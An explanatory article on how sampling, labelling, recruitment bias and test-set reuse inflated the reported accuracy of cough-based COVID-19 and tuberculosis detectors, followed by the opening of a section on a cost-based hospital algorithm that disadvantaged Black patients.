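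The team estimated that about 2,660 volunteers were positive and roughly ten times as many were negative. It used all the positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives, 5,320 people in total. It trained the model on 4,256 of them and tested it on the other 1,064. Among people who had taken an official test, sensitivity was 98.5%, specificity was 94.2% and the AUC was 0.97. Among people without symptoms, the model detected every infection, with a specificity of 83.2%.

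COVID-19 resembles many other illnesses, so self-diagnosis is an unreliable label. Someone with a fever and a dry cough in April 2020 might reasonably have assumed they had it. A model trained on such answers may learn how people with a fever and a cough sound, whatever the cause. The team reported its main results only for officially tested people, which avoids scoring the model against guesses, but its training data still included them.

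The model was 18% better at classifying officially tested people than self-diagnosed ones. Laguarta and colleagues plausibly attributed the gap to mistakes in self-diagnosis, but tests were scarce at the time, so people with an official positive result may also have been sicker and therefore easier to tell apart from healthy volunteers.

The paper does not describe a third group of people held back for a final test. The team tried several simpler networks without success before settling on its design, and it chose the model's thresholds from results on the same 1,064 people. Both steps could have made the scores higher than they would be on new volunteers.

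One component of the model was first trained to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, which it did with 86% accuracy. The team reasoned that a network sensitive to small differences between coughs would also help detect disease, and this component turned out to be the most useful one. But if infection was more common among the Spanish-speaking volunteers, the component could also have helped the model predict infection from a volunteer's language.

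Laguarta and colleagues wrote that their tool could "test the whole world on a daily, or even hourly basis" at almost no cost. To limit false alarms, they proposed screening people in groups of 25 and raising an alarm only if at least three tested positive. They calculated that this would wrongly flag 1% of groups with no infections.

That figure does not fit the specificity they reported. If 5.8% of uninfected people test positive, independently of each other, about 17% of uninfected groups will have three or more false positives. For people without symptoms, the false-positive rate was 16.8%, which would flag about 82% of uninfected groups. The 1% is close to what a false-positive rate of 1.5% would give, so the team may have used the 98.5% sensitivity in place of the specificity.

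### How four projects collected their recordings

Three other collections became standard sources for cough research. COUGHVID came from the Swiss university EPFL, Coswara from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and COVID-19 Sounds from the University of Cambridge. Like the MIT team's collection, all three included recordings that volunteers made on their own phones and computers, but the volunteers answered different questions about infection in each.

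| Collection | Positives | Evidence of infection | Time limit | Repeat speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | About 2,660 people | Official test, doctor's opinion or own opinion | Diagnosis within 7 days | Number of people is an estimate |
| COUGHVID | 1,155 recordings | Volunteer's statement | None | No speaker identifier |
| Coswara | 674 people | Test result, mostly from people recruited through hospitals and health centres | Positive test within 14 days | Returning speakers marked |
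| COVID-19 Sounds (English speakers) | 514 people | Test result reported by the volunteer | Test within 14 days | App asked for a new recording every two days |

Orlandic, Teijeiro and Atienza (2021) explain in *The COUGHVID crowdsourcing dataset* that they wanted people to be able to send a cough with one click. The questionnaire was optional, and volunteers could describe themselves as healthy, as having symptoms but no diagnosis, or as diagnosed with COVID-19. This made it easy to gather more than 25,000 recordings, but nobody can verify the diagnoses.

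The team checked whether the positive recordings came from places where the virus was circulating, and found that 94.9% came from countries with more than 20 new confirmed cases per million people in the previous two weeks. This is weak support for the labels, because 20 per million is one person in 50,000. The share was almost as high, 93.1%, for people who reported symptoms but no diagnosis.

Four doctors also listened to 1,000 recordings each and chose the most likely diagnosis. On 130 recordings that several of them heard, they agreed on the diagnosis barely more than expected by chance (kappa 0.07). They agreed moderately well about nasal congestion (0.41). Doctors can therefore label some audible features of a cough, but their opinions cannot replace a test for the virus.

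A delay between the test and the recording can also distort what a model learns. Orlandic and colleagues cite evidence that many patients still have a cough two to three weeks after a positive test. If most infected volunteers record themselves in their second week of illness, a model may learn to recognise a lingering cough. It could then miss people in the first days of infection, when a warning would prevent more infections.

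Where people record themselves can also introduce bias. Bhattacharya, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *Coswara* that more than 95% of their infected participants came through hospitals and health centres, which made the labels more reliable. But the team also advertised the website on social media, and if most uninfected people took part from home, the sound of a hospital room could reveal the label. Laguarta and colleagues argued that a wide range of devices and browsers reduced the risk of bias from any one device, but this is true only if infected and uninfected people use a similar mix.

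In Coswara's test set, 45 of the 96 infected people wore a mask while recording, compared with 36 of the 291 uninfected people. A program that detected only masks would have an AUC of about 0.67. Coswara's detector had an AUC of 0.915, and it still scored 0.909 among people without masks, so masks explain little of its performance. But the detector also used participants' reported symptoms, so 0.915 does not measure how well it could detect infection from sound alone.

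Developers are still using these recordings. *Speech-based respiratory diagnostics* describes another COVID-19 detector built on Coswara, which its developers accessed in July 2024.

### What the Cambridge team found when it added the faults on purpose

The Cambridge team called its first results preliminary in *Exploring Automatic Diagnosis of COVID-19 from Crowdsourced Respiratory Sound Data* (Brown and Han, 2020). The team then tested how much common faults in data collection could change a model's score.

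By April 2021 the project had 75,201 samples from 36,364 people, each normally consisting of coughs, breathing and a sentence read aloud. Han, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Sounds of COVID-19*, removed 61,615 samples because the volunteer had not reported a test result. They also removed poor recordings, recordings made too long after the test, and those from people who did not speak English. That left 5,240 samples from 2,478 people, about 7% of the original samples.

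For their main test, they balanced the infected and uninfected groups by age and sex and kept every speaker in either the training set or the test set. The AUC was 0.71. They then kept the same type of model but changed how they chose the recordings:

| Choice of recordings | Overall AUC | AUC within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups, new speakers only | 0.71 | Men 0.71, women 0.73 |
| Some speakers in both training and test sets | 0.80 | Speakers already heard 0.90, new speakers 0.70 |
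| 85% of uninfected people were women | 0.75 | Men 0.62, women 0.66 |
| All uninfected people were over 39 | 0.80 | Aged 40–49 0.70, aged 60 and over 0.62 |
| All uninfected people were under 39 | 0.65 | Aged 16–39 0.60 |
| Many infected people spoke Italian | 0.77 | English speakers 0.61, Italian speakers 0.42 |

The experiment with repeated speakers, a case of data leakage, gives the clearest result. Han and colleagues' model scored 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95) on people who were also in its training data and 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) on new people. The gap appeared even though participants had contributed only about 1.5 samples each. COUGHVID has no speaker identifiers, so its users cannot reliably prevent this kind of leakage.

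In the language experiment, 48 of the 100 infected people in the test set spoke Italian, compared with two of the 100 uninfected people. Recognising Italian alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The model labelled 98% of the samples from infected Italian speakers as infected, but also every sample from the two uninfected Italian speakers. It detected only 25% of the samples from infected English speakers.

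Most of this effect came from speech. A model using only the spoken sentence scored 0.77 overall and 0.60 among English speakers, while one using only coughs scored 0.64 and 0.59. Language is therefore probably a smaller problem for cough detectors than for voice detectors, although the MIT component shows that coughs can contain some information about the speaker's language.

The sex and age experiments show that an overall score can hide poor performance within each group. When most uninfected people were women, the model tended to classify women as healthy, and it detected only 23% of infected samples from women. Biased data do not always raise the overall score, which fell to 0.65 when all the uninfected people were young. The confidence intervals for several overall scores overlap with that of the balanced test, so the differences within each experiment are better evidence than small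 differences between experiments.

Even in the balanced test, the model could have used symptoms as a shortcut, because the team had matched the groups by age and sex but not by symptoms. In the test set, 144 of the 162 infected samples came from people with symptoms, compared with 89 of the 162 uninfected samples. Asking people whether they had symptoms would therefore give an AUC of about 0.67, close to the model's 0.71. The model still had an AUC of 0.66 among people with symptoms, so it had probably learned something else too. A later UK study matched participants on symptoms to find out how much.

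### Why small studies report better results

By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that audio could reveal COVID-19, according to a count by the UK study's researchers. Of these, 75 reported an AUC above 0.75, or an equivalent F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value), and 44 reported a score above 0.90. The balanced Cambridge model's score of 0.71 would have been among the lowest.

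Many of the studies were small. Gómez Aleixandre, Elgendi and Menon (2022), in *The Use of Audio Signals for Detecting COVID-19*, reviewed 48 papers and judged 13 of them promising, but several used datasets with fewer than 200 samples. Han and colleagues mention earlier studies with 19, 51 and 88 participants.

Visar Berisha and Julie Liss, speech researchers at Arizona State University, have studied how sample size affects attempts to detect dementia from speech. In *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues found that among 51 published classifiers, reported accuracy fell as studies got larger, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. They later extended the comparison to 77 papers in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022).

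Part of the explanation is that speech studies often measure hundreds or thousands of features in only tens or hundreds of people. Suppose a study has five ill people and five healthy ones, and a program examines 1,000 random yes-or-no features. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. With 20 people, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

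A small test set also gives an unreliable score. Berisha and colleagues cite a study of depression and brain scans in which measured accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% with 100 test patients, and from 35% to 95% with 20.

Developers can then make the problem worse by trying many models on the same test set. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 80% on a test set of 20 patients. If a team tries ten such models with independent results, the chance that at least one reaches 80% is about 41%. In practice, versions of a model tend to make similar mistakes, so the true chance would be lower, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

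Selective publication has a similar effect across teams. If 20 teams run the same small study and only those that reach 80% accuracy publish, readers will see only the one or two impressive results. In Scientific American's *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, Berisha and Liss write that weaker models end up in the "file drawer". A large study is much less likely to overestimate a model's accuracy by 20 points, so selective publication distorts the results of large studies less.

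Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, combined these effects in a formula for the accuracy a team observes with *n* participants:

observed accuracy = *A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*

Here *A* is the best accuracy that models could reach with unlimited data. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so the second term is a penalty that shrinks as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is random error. Its average is above zero because models overfit to the test set, and both its average and its spread shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The team assumed that researchers publish only results above some threshold, then estimated *A* from the published results.

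They compared three of their estimates with later, larger brain-scan studies:

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy in a later study | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The later result fell within the interval for two conditions but well below it for autism, so the correction may not remove all of the overestimate in accuracy. Larger studies may also include milder or more varied patients, which would lower accuracy even without overfitting or selective publication. The formula cannot easily separate this effect from the other two.

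The labels, the volunteers and the choices made on the test set are more likely causes of the MIT result than a small sample, because the dataset had thousands of people.

*SpeechDx* (2026) reports that current speech and audio models still do not reliably detect illness from speech in its 27 tests, which are drawn from 13 datasets. Many of those datasets compare healthy people with patients who have been ill for years, and telling these two groups apart should be easier than detecting an illness early.

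### ResApp's smartphone test

ResApp Health, an Australian company, developed software to diagnose respiratory illness from coughs recorded on a smartphone. In March 2022 it announced results from a trial of its COVID-19 test involving 741 people in the United States and India, 446 of whom were infected. The test had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%. The following month, Pfizer agreed to buy ResApp for about A$100 million.

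A follow-up study that June found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%. If 10,000 people were screened and 5% of them were infected, a detector with the accuracy first reported would find 460 infections and give 1,900 false alarms. With the accuracy found in the follow-up, it would find 420 infections and give 3,990 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten people with a positive result would have COVID-19.

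The fall could mean that the developers had fitted the first version too closely to its trial participants, but a different mix of patients could also have caused it. Pfizer completed the purchase later in 2022 at a higher price, about A$179 million. ResApp also had products for other respiratory illnesses and for sleep apnoea, so the price is weak evidence of how much Pfizer valued the COVID-19 test.

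## The UK study that linked recordings to PCR tests

In early 2021 the UK Health Security Agency set up a study to check reports that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a voice. The study took its infection labels from laboratory tests rather than volunteers' own reports. It also collected enough information about each person for statisticians to investigate what a model was detecting. The statisticians' best model scored about as well as many published ones, but its score fell when they compared infected and uninfected people who had similar symptoms.

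### How the agency collected the recordings

*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection, which ran from March 2021 to March 2022. The agency invited adults who had recently taken a coronavirus test to complete an online survey and make four recordings on their own phone or computer. They read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", made three sharp "ha" sounds, coughed once, and then three times in a row. They also entered a code that linked the recordings to their test result.

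Invitations went out through two existing programmes. REACT-1 was a survey that tested random samples of people in England to estimate how common the virus was. NHS Test and Trace was the public testing service, which people were supposed to use if they had symptoms, had been in contact with a case or had tested positive on a rapid test. Few people in a random sample are infected, so the agency used Test and Trace to recruit more infected people.

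The study had 72,999 participants. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) removed 5,157 records before the analysis in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Some were missing a PCR result or recordings, or had contradictory answers about symptoms. Others came from people who had recorded themselves more than ten days after their result, or whose test had gone to a laboratory under investigation for errors. That left 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

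The labels were much better than those in the volunteer datasets described earlier, but the data still had weaknesses. Many participants already knew their result when they made the recordings, which could have affected their mood or where they recorded. The survey did not collect information about the device they used. It was available only in English, and about 12% of the 295,493 people contacted in five of the REACT-1 rounds took part.

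Before running the main analysis, the team wrote down which comparisons it would make and fixed the training and test sets. This *pre-specified analysis plan* kept the researchers from trying many ways of dividing the data and reporting the split with the most striking result.

### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

The study had recruitment bias because infection and symptoms both affected who took part. Most infected participants came from Test and Trace, which they had usually contacted because they felt ill. At first, the agency invited Test and Trace users only after a positive result. Most uninfected participants came from the random survey and felt well.

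Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the 37,018 usable submissions made by late November 2021:

| Recruited through | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

Someone who knew only which programme had recruited each participant could identify infection with a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 96.0%. The recordings do not name the programme, but a model may detect from them that one group is coughing and congested and the other is not.

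Coppock and colleagues compared their participants with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected. In that population, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms:

| Group | General population | Study participants |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 1.3% | 33.4% |
| Infected, without symptoms | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 19.6% | 17.5% |
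| Uninfected, without symptoms | 78.4% | 47.8% |

Infected people with symptoms were about 26 times as common in the study as in the general population, but infected people without symptoms were only about twice as common. As a result, the correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 in the study, compared with 0.15 in the general population.

Selection by symptoms explains only part of that increase. The correlation also rises when a study enrols a higher proportion of infected people, even if it chooses them at random. If 35% of participants had been infected, as in the study, but symptoms had been as common in each group as in the general population, the correlation would have been about 0.45.

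The AUC does not depend on the share of people who are infected, so it is a better measure for comparing the general population with the study. Asking only "Do you have any symptoms?" would give an AUC of 0.73 in the general population and 0.85 in the study.

### Why selection can create a false link

COVID-19 causes symptoms, so some of the correlation between symptoms and infection is real. But the way a study selects participants can also make infection correlate with something unrelated to it. Suppose 20% of people have hay fever, whether or not they are infected. A study recruits its infected participants from a testing service and its uninfected participants from a random survey.

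1. Of 1,000 infected people, 200 have hay fever and 800 do not.
2. A blocked nose prompts people to get tested, so 80% of those with hay fever use the service, compared with 40% of the others.
3. The study therefore enrols 160 infected people with hay fever and 320 without it, so a third of its infected participants have hay fever.
4. The random survey ignores symptoms, so 20% of the uninfected participants have hay fever.

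In this study, participants with hay fever were more likely to be infected, although hay fever neither causes COVID-19 nor results from it. A model that learned to detect a blocked nose would therefore do better than chance on any test set drawn from the same participants, but among the public it would only identify people with hay fever.

Infection and hay fever both influence who enrols, so enrolment is a common effect of the two, which statisticians call a *collider*. Studying only people with one value of a collider, such as "enrolled", can create or change an association between its causes. Enrolment can affect the association between age and infection in the same way. The infected participants in Pigoli and colleagues' data were typically 12 years younger than the uninfected ones, which may partly reflect vaccination but also who used each testing programme.

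### What remained after matching

Epidemiologists often deal with this problem by *matching*, or comparing groups with the same mix of possible confounders. Coppock and colleagues sorted test participants by recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether the person had any symptoms at all. Within each combination, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, chosen at random.

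For example, if one combination contained 40 infected women and six uninfected women, the team would keep six of each and discard the other 34 infected women. This is wasteful, since the team drew a matched test set of 1,814 people from a set of 11,121.

The researchers tried three kinds of model. The best was usually a *transformer*, a type of neural network, which had first learned general patterns from about two million other audio clips. It did better on the spoken sentence than on coughs:

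| Test set | People | AUC, sentence | AUC, three coughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 | 0.809 |
| Places, languages and ethnic groups held out of training | 11,121 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Recordings made after 29 November 2021 | 30,824 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 | 0.577 |
| Matched, after 29 November 2021 | 4,196 | 0.621 | 0.569 |

The second and third test sets contained kinds of people or a period absent from the training data. But the agency had recruited most of the infected participants through Test and Trace and most of the uninfected ones through REACT-1, so detecting audible symptoms still helped the model. The AUC fell close to chance only when the team removed that advantage.

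Poor training data could also explain the low matched score, because a model that can succeed in training by detecting symptoms would gain little accuracy from learning anything subtler. The team trained the transformer again on 5,198 matched people. On recordings of the spoken sentence, its AUC was 0.635 on the first matched test set and 0.604 on the later one, so matching the training data made little difference. However, this training set was much smaller than the original, and a model might need more examples to learn a faint sign of infection.

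Pigoli and colleagues also compared two simple models, one trained on the audio and the other on the participants' *metadata*, meaning the information about them other than the recordings. On a random split, the metadata model had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the audio model.

On the matched test set, the metadata model scored 0.59 and the audio model 0.60. The metadata model's score suggests that matching had not removed every difference between the groups. For example, the matching variables did not include fever, fatigue or loss of smell.

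### The search for unmeasured confounders

The transformer's AUC of 0.62 is better than chance, so its predictions reflected some difference between the recordings of infected and uninfected people. That difference may have been a sound caused by the virus, but it could also have been an unreported symptom or a difference in where people recorded themselves. Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of identifying the cause.

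The researchers described each recording using only the main ways in which *uninfected* people's recordings differ from one another. This description should leave out anything specific to COVID-19, so if a model could recognise an infected person from it, the researchers attributed that success to confounding. When they removed those people from the matched test set, the average of the transformer's sensitivity and specificity fell to 0.51, where 0.50 is chance.

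This is weak evidence that confounding explains the rest. Two models trained on the same recordings will tend to classify the same people correctly, so removing the people one model gets right will usually lower the other's score too.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. The AUC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. If the replacements contained no trace of the virus, something else must have kept the AUC above chance. The researchers took this as a sign of some unmeasured confounding but called the overall results inconclusive.

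### Does a recording add anything to a list of symptoms?

The matched score does not measure how well the model would work in practice, because matching is designed to remove the benefit of hearing a cough or a blocked nose, which a real screening test could use. A health service would want to know whether it could learn more from a recording than from a few questions.

The team drew test sets of participants in proportions meant to resemble the general population. In each set, 65% of the infected people had symptoms, while the share of uninfected people with symptoms varied. The researchers compared the transformer with a model that used reported symptoms, existing respiratory conditions, and personal details such as age and smoking. A third model combined all of this information with the transformer's output.

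| Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC, audio | AUC, symptoms | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

In the middle version, adding audio raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787, an improvement very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹). In every hundred pairs of one infected and one uninfected person, the combined model would give the infected person the higher score in about three more pairs.

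The symptoms model could probably have been better, because it did not use fever or loss of smell, although the survey asked about both. The comparison may therefore overstate what audio adds to a full questionnaire. But people who knew they were infected may have paid more attention to their symptoms and reported more of them, which would have made the questionnaire look better than it would be for people still waiting to be tested.

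The researchers repeated the comparison on the Cambridge recordings, which Han and colleagues had collected from volunteers. This time the symptoms model included fever and loss of smell. Its AUC on the Cambridge test set was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), compared with 0.68 (0.62 to 0.74) for the transformer and 0.66 for the Cambridge team's own audio model. These audio scores are for coughs, but results for breathing and voice were similar.

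This replication supports the finding that symptoms predict infection better than audio. It is less useful for judging whether adding audio to symptoms improves prediction, a comparison more favourable to audio. The Cambridge labels also relied on volunteers to report their own test results.

### What a false alarm costs

An AUC treats all thresholds alike and does not account for the consequences of a mistake. Coppock and colleagues therefore also calculated *expected utility*, the average benefit of testing one person after subtracting the harm. With *π* for the share of people infected, the formula is:

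expected utility = *π* × [(*u*TP − *u*FN) × sensitivity + *u*FN] + (1 − *π*) × [(*u*TN − *u*FP) × specificity + *u*FP]

Each *u* is the value of one outcome: a true positive (TP), false negative (FN), true negative (TN) or false positive (FP). The team measured all of them in infections prevented:

- A true positive is worth *R* − *ε*. *R* is the number of people the infected person would otherwise have infected, and *ε* is the harm done by isolation, such as lost schooling or work.
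- A false positive is worth −*ε*, because someone isolates for nothing.
- A true negative is worth 0.
- A false negative is worth −*δ*, where *δ* is the number of extra infections caused by false reassurance.

In the main analysis, *R* was 1 or 1.5, *ε* was 0.02 or 0.2, and *δ* was 0. An *ε* of 0.02 means that isolating 50 people does as much harm as one infection.

Take the question about having any symptoms, which has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80% in the illustrative general population. With 2% of people infected, *R* = 1 and *ε* = 0.02, the calculation is:

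0.02 × (0.98 × 0.65) + 0.98 × (0.02 × 0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01274 − 0.00392 = 0.00882

For 10,000 people, this is a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 88 infections. The question would flag 130 of the 200 infected people and 1,960 of the 9,800 uninfected ones. Isolating the 130 infected people would prevent 130 infections, and isolating all 2,090 flagged people would do harm equivalent to about 42 infections.

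If *ε* were 0.2, the harm would equal that of 418 infections, and the programme would do more harm than good. The health service would then need a stricter threshold, or should not isolate anyone based on this question. The harm of isolation can matter much more than a small change in AUC.

The team calculated each model's highest expected utility, at its best threshold. Adding audio to symptoms raised this utility for some combinations of prevalence, *R* and *ε*, but lowered it for others. The calculation assumes that everyone who tests positive isolates and infects nobody, which overstates every model's utility.

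### How far the conclusion goes

The phrase "no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers" in the paper's title is fair for audio used alone, which did worse than symptoms in every version of the general population and again on the Cambridge data. It is a little too strong for audio used with symptoms, because the combined model had a higher AUC in all three versions. The expected-utility results explain why the researchers were unimpressed by that gain, but they do not negate it.

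Coppock and colleagues mention that audio might still be useful when people have a reason to lie about their symptoms, such as wanting to board a flight. It might also be useful for *passive monitoring*, in which a device checks sounds for signs of illness without anyone filling in a form. In those cases the audio model would only have to be good enough to act on, even if it did not beat a questionnaire.

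However, the study offers little direct evidence about passive monitoring. Its participants coughed on request, and a deliberate cough can differ in length and force from an involuntary one. The best results also came from recordings of a set sentence, which a device running in the background would almost never pick up. Better audio methods might detect more, and the team has made the cough and exhalation recordings freely available so that others can try. The recordings of the sentence are available only by application, because people can be identified from their voices.

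### Seven recommendations

Coppock and colleagues ended with advice for future studies:

1. Record how participants were recruited, along with their symptoms, age and other relevant details, and share this information with the audio.
2. Measure recruitment bias and correct for it, for example by matching.
3. Plan recruitment so that matching will not discard most of the data.
4. Report how much a model adds to existing methods.
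5. Test it on people like those who will use it.
6. Calculate its expected utility.
7. Repeat the study elsewhere, ideally with random samples or a pilot in real use.

The third would have helped this study most. Pigoli and colleagues note a shortage of people who had symptoms but tested negative, and advise future teams to watch for such gaps during collection and recruit more of the missing group. The agency widened its Test and Trace invitations in November 2021 to include a random sample of people with any result, but it had already been collecting data for eight months.

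### Have tuberculosis researchers followed the advice?

Tuberculosis is now one of the main targets of cough research. It killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, and laboratory tests are hard to provide in many of the places where it is common. *Triage* tests could help by identifying who should have a laboratory test. *A dataset of Solicited Cough Sound for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* gives the World Health Organization's (WHO) target for a community triage test as at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

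That dataset, known as CODA, follows several of the recommendations. It includes detailed clinical information and laboratory results for adults in seven countries who had all sought care with a persistent cough. The people without tuberculosis were also ill, so a model could not succeed just by separating the sick from the healthy. In an open competition based on the data, the 11 cough models had AUCs between 0.689 and 0.743. A model that used only clinical and personal details, which a health worker could find out by asking, scored 0.817. The best model that combined these details with coughs was again only slightly better, at 0.832.

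*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested the competition models on recordings from 303 coughing adults in Lima, Peru. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.480 to 0.615, so careful recruitment had not been enough to make them work in a new country.

In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) studied why cough models perform worse on new datasets, using CODA and two other datasets, from Kenya and Zambia. Their models reached an AUC of up to 0.76 on new people from the dataset they were trained on, but often scored below 0.6 on the other datasets. Two of the researchers had also helped to create COUGHVID, the volunteer collection of COVID-19 coughs.

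In CODA, both the type of phone and the share of participants with tuberculosis varied by country. The team rebuilt the competition's best method and found that its predictions also varied by country. Where the share of participants with tuberculosis was 10 percentage points higher, the average predicted risk for people *without* the disease was about 12 points higher. The competition had avoided one form of recruitment bias, but pooling data from different countries had introduced another shortcut. A more cautious design, which balanced the training data by country as well as by diagnosis, reduced the effect to about 3 points. That design differed in other ways too, so balancing may not explain the whole reduction.

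The Zambian data allowed a cleaner test, because several devices had recorded the same people at the same time. Models usually did worse on a device they had not been trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a single phone and tested on a professional recorder, the AUC was 0.655, 0.675 or 0.725, depending on the phone. Training on all three phones gave 0.732, which is 0.047 above the single-phone average but only 0.007 above the best phone, so choosing a good device may matter nearly as much as using several.

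Zhang and colleagues also built the kind of baseline the UK team recommended, a simple model using nine facts such as age, HIV status, fever and weight loss. Trained in Zambia, it scored 0.75 there, 0.65 on the Kenyan data and 0.66 on CODA. They conclude that differences in recording, more than differences between populations, are probably the main reason cough models fail elsewhere. But the baseline's score also fell by about 0.10 on the other two datasets, so differences between patients must matter too.

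Other recent studies have adopted only some of the advice. Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis*, recorded 500 people at two Zambian hospitals. They tried to balance the groups by age and gender, and they included 150 patients with other respiratory diseases. To prevent infection, they recorded tuberculosis patients after everyone else, so background noise could have differed between the groups. However, the model's AUC was only 0.586 when they tested it on background noise instead of coughs, so noise explains little of the result.

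But Ma and colleagues recruited their three groups separately and included only people without symptoms in the healthy group, so asking about symptoms would perfectly separate that group from the tuberculosis patients. The audio model's AUC was 0.904 against healthy people, 0.801 against patients with other respiratory diseases and 0.852 against both groups together. The 0.801 is the most relevant to a clinic, where nearly everyone considered for a test is ill.

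The choice of comparison group also affects whether the test meets the WHO target. With clinical information added, the model met the target against everyone else, with a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 73.1%. It missed the target against the other respiratory patients, where its reported sensitivity was 80.6%.

Many studies in the wider literature still select patients in ways that risk bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies published by the end of 2024. Seven had enough data to combine, and their pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 89% would meet the WHO target. However, the reviewers judged ten of the 14 to be at high risk of bias in how they selected patients, and combining studies does not remove that bias. Only one of the 14 had tested its model in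 clinical use.

Most of those studies predate the UK paper or appeared soon after it, so they reveal little about its influence. The problem persists in newer work. *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers*, from 2025, rightly notes that few teams test on outside data, but one of its own outside tests takes 315 people with tuberculosis from one dataset and 315 healthy people from another. As with the early COVID-19 X-ray detectors, a model could pass by recognising which dataset a recording came from. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, says that developers still run many of the evaluations and use only internal validation.

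There are signs of better practice. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, propose a standard way to test models on CODA. The method divides the data by person and combines the audio with clinical data. The Stop TB Partnership's list of available tools, *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring*, states whether each evaluation was internal or external. Expected utility seems to have had less influence, perhaps because the WHO target gives developers two fixed numbers to aim for, whatever the prevalence. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the target will find nine cases and raise 297 false alarms per 1,000 people.

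The case for passive monitoring may be stronger in tuberculosis than in COVID-19. *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda* notes that when health workers screen whole populations, about half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis report no symptoms. A questionnaire would miss these people, so a device could help more. The Ugandan researchers used phones to count coughs over time, rather than trying to recognise the disease from the sound of each cough. Models trained on CODA have learned only from adults who came to a clinic with a cough, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would find the people a questionnaire misses.

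## An algorithm that used health costs to measure health needs

Unlike cough researchers, who have to find volunteers and establish who is ill, health insurers already hold records of their members' diagnoses, treatments and payments, because doctors and hospitals must supply this information to get paid. These records, called *claims data*, are cheap and cover millions of people. A 2019 study of a widely used American algorithm showed how claims data can mislead. Hospitals used the algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, but its developers had trained it to predict how much patients would cost. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

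### From a doctor's visit to a claim

Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her doctor about a numb foot. The doctor examines her, orders a blood sugar test and writes a note. The doctor or a professional coder translates the visit into standard codes for her illnesses and for the examination and test. The clinic sends the codes to her insurer with the date and the charge. The insurer checks that her policy covers the services, pays some or all of the bill and stores the record.

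A developer who obtains that record years later will be missing a lot of information:

- **Care she did not seek.** If she had ignored the numbness, there would be no claim.
- **Care nobody billed.** A doctor who notices her high blood pressure but gets paid for treating the foot may not code it.
- **Test results.** The claim shows that a laboratory measured her blood sugar, but not the result.
- **Severity.** Some codes distinguish stages of a disease, but two people with the same code can be very differently ill.

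*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index, using a doctor's diagnosis as the label. The model underestimated the risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

Diagnosis codes in insurance claims are more complete for patients in hospital. *Comparison of Medicare claims-based Clostridioides difficile infection epidemiologic case classification algorithms* found a matching code in the claims of older Americans for 81% of laboratory-confirmed cases of this gut infection. Most of the cases without a code were in patients who had not been hospitalised.

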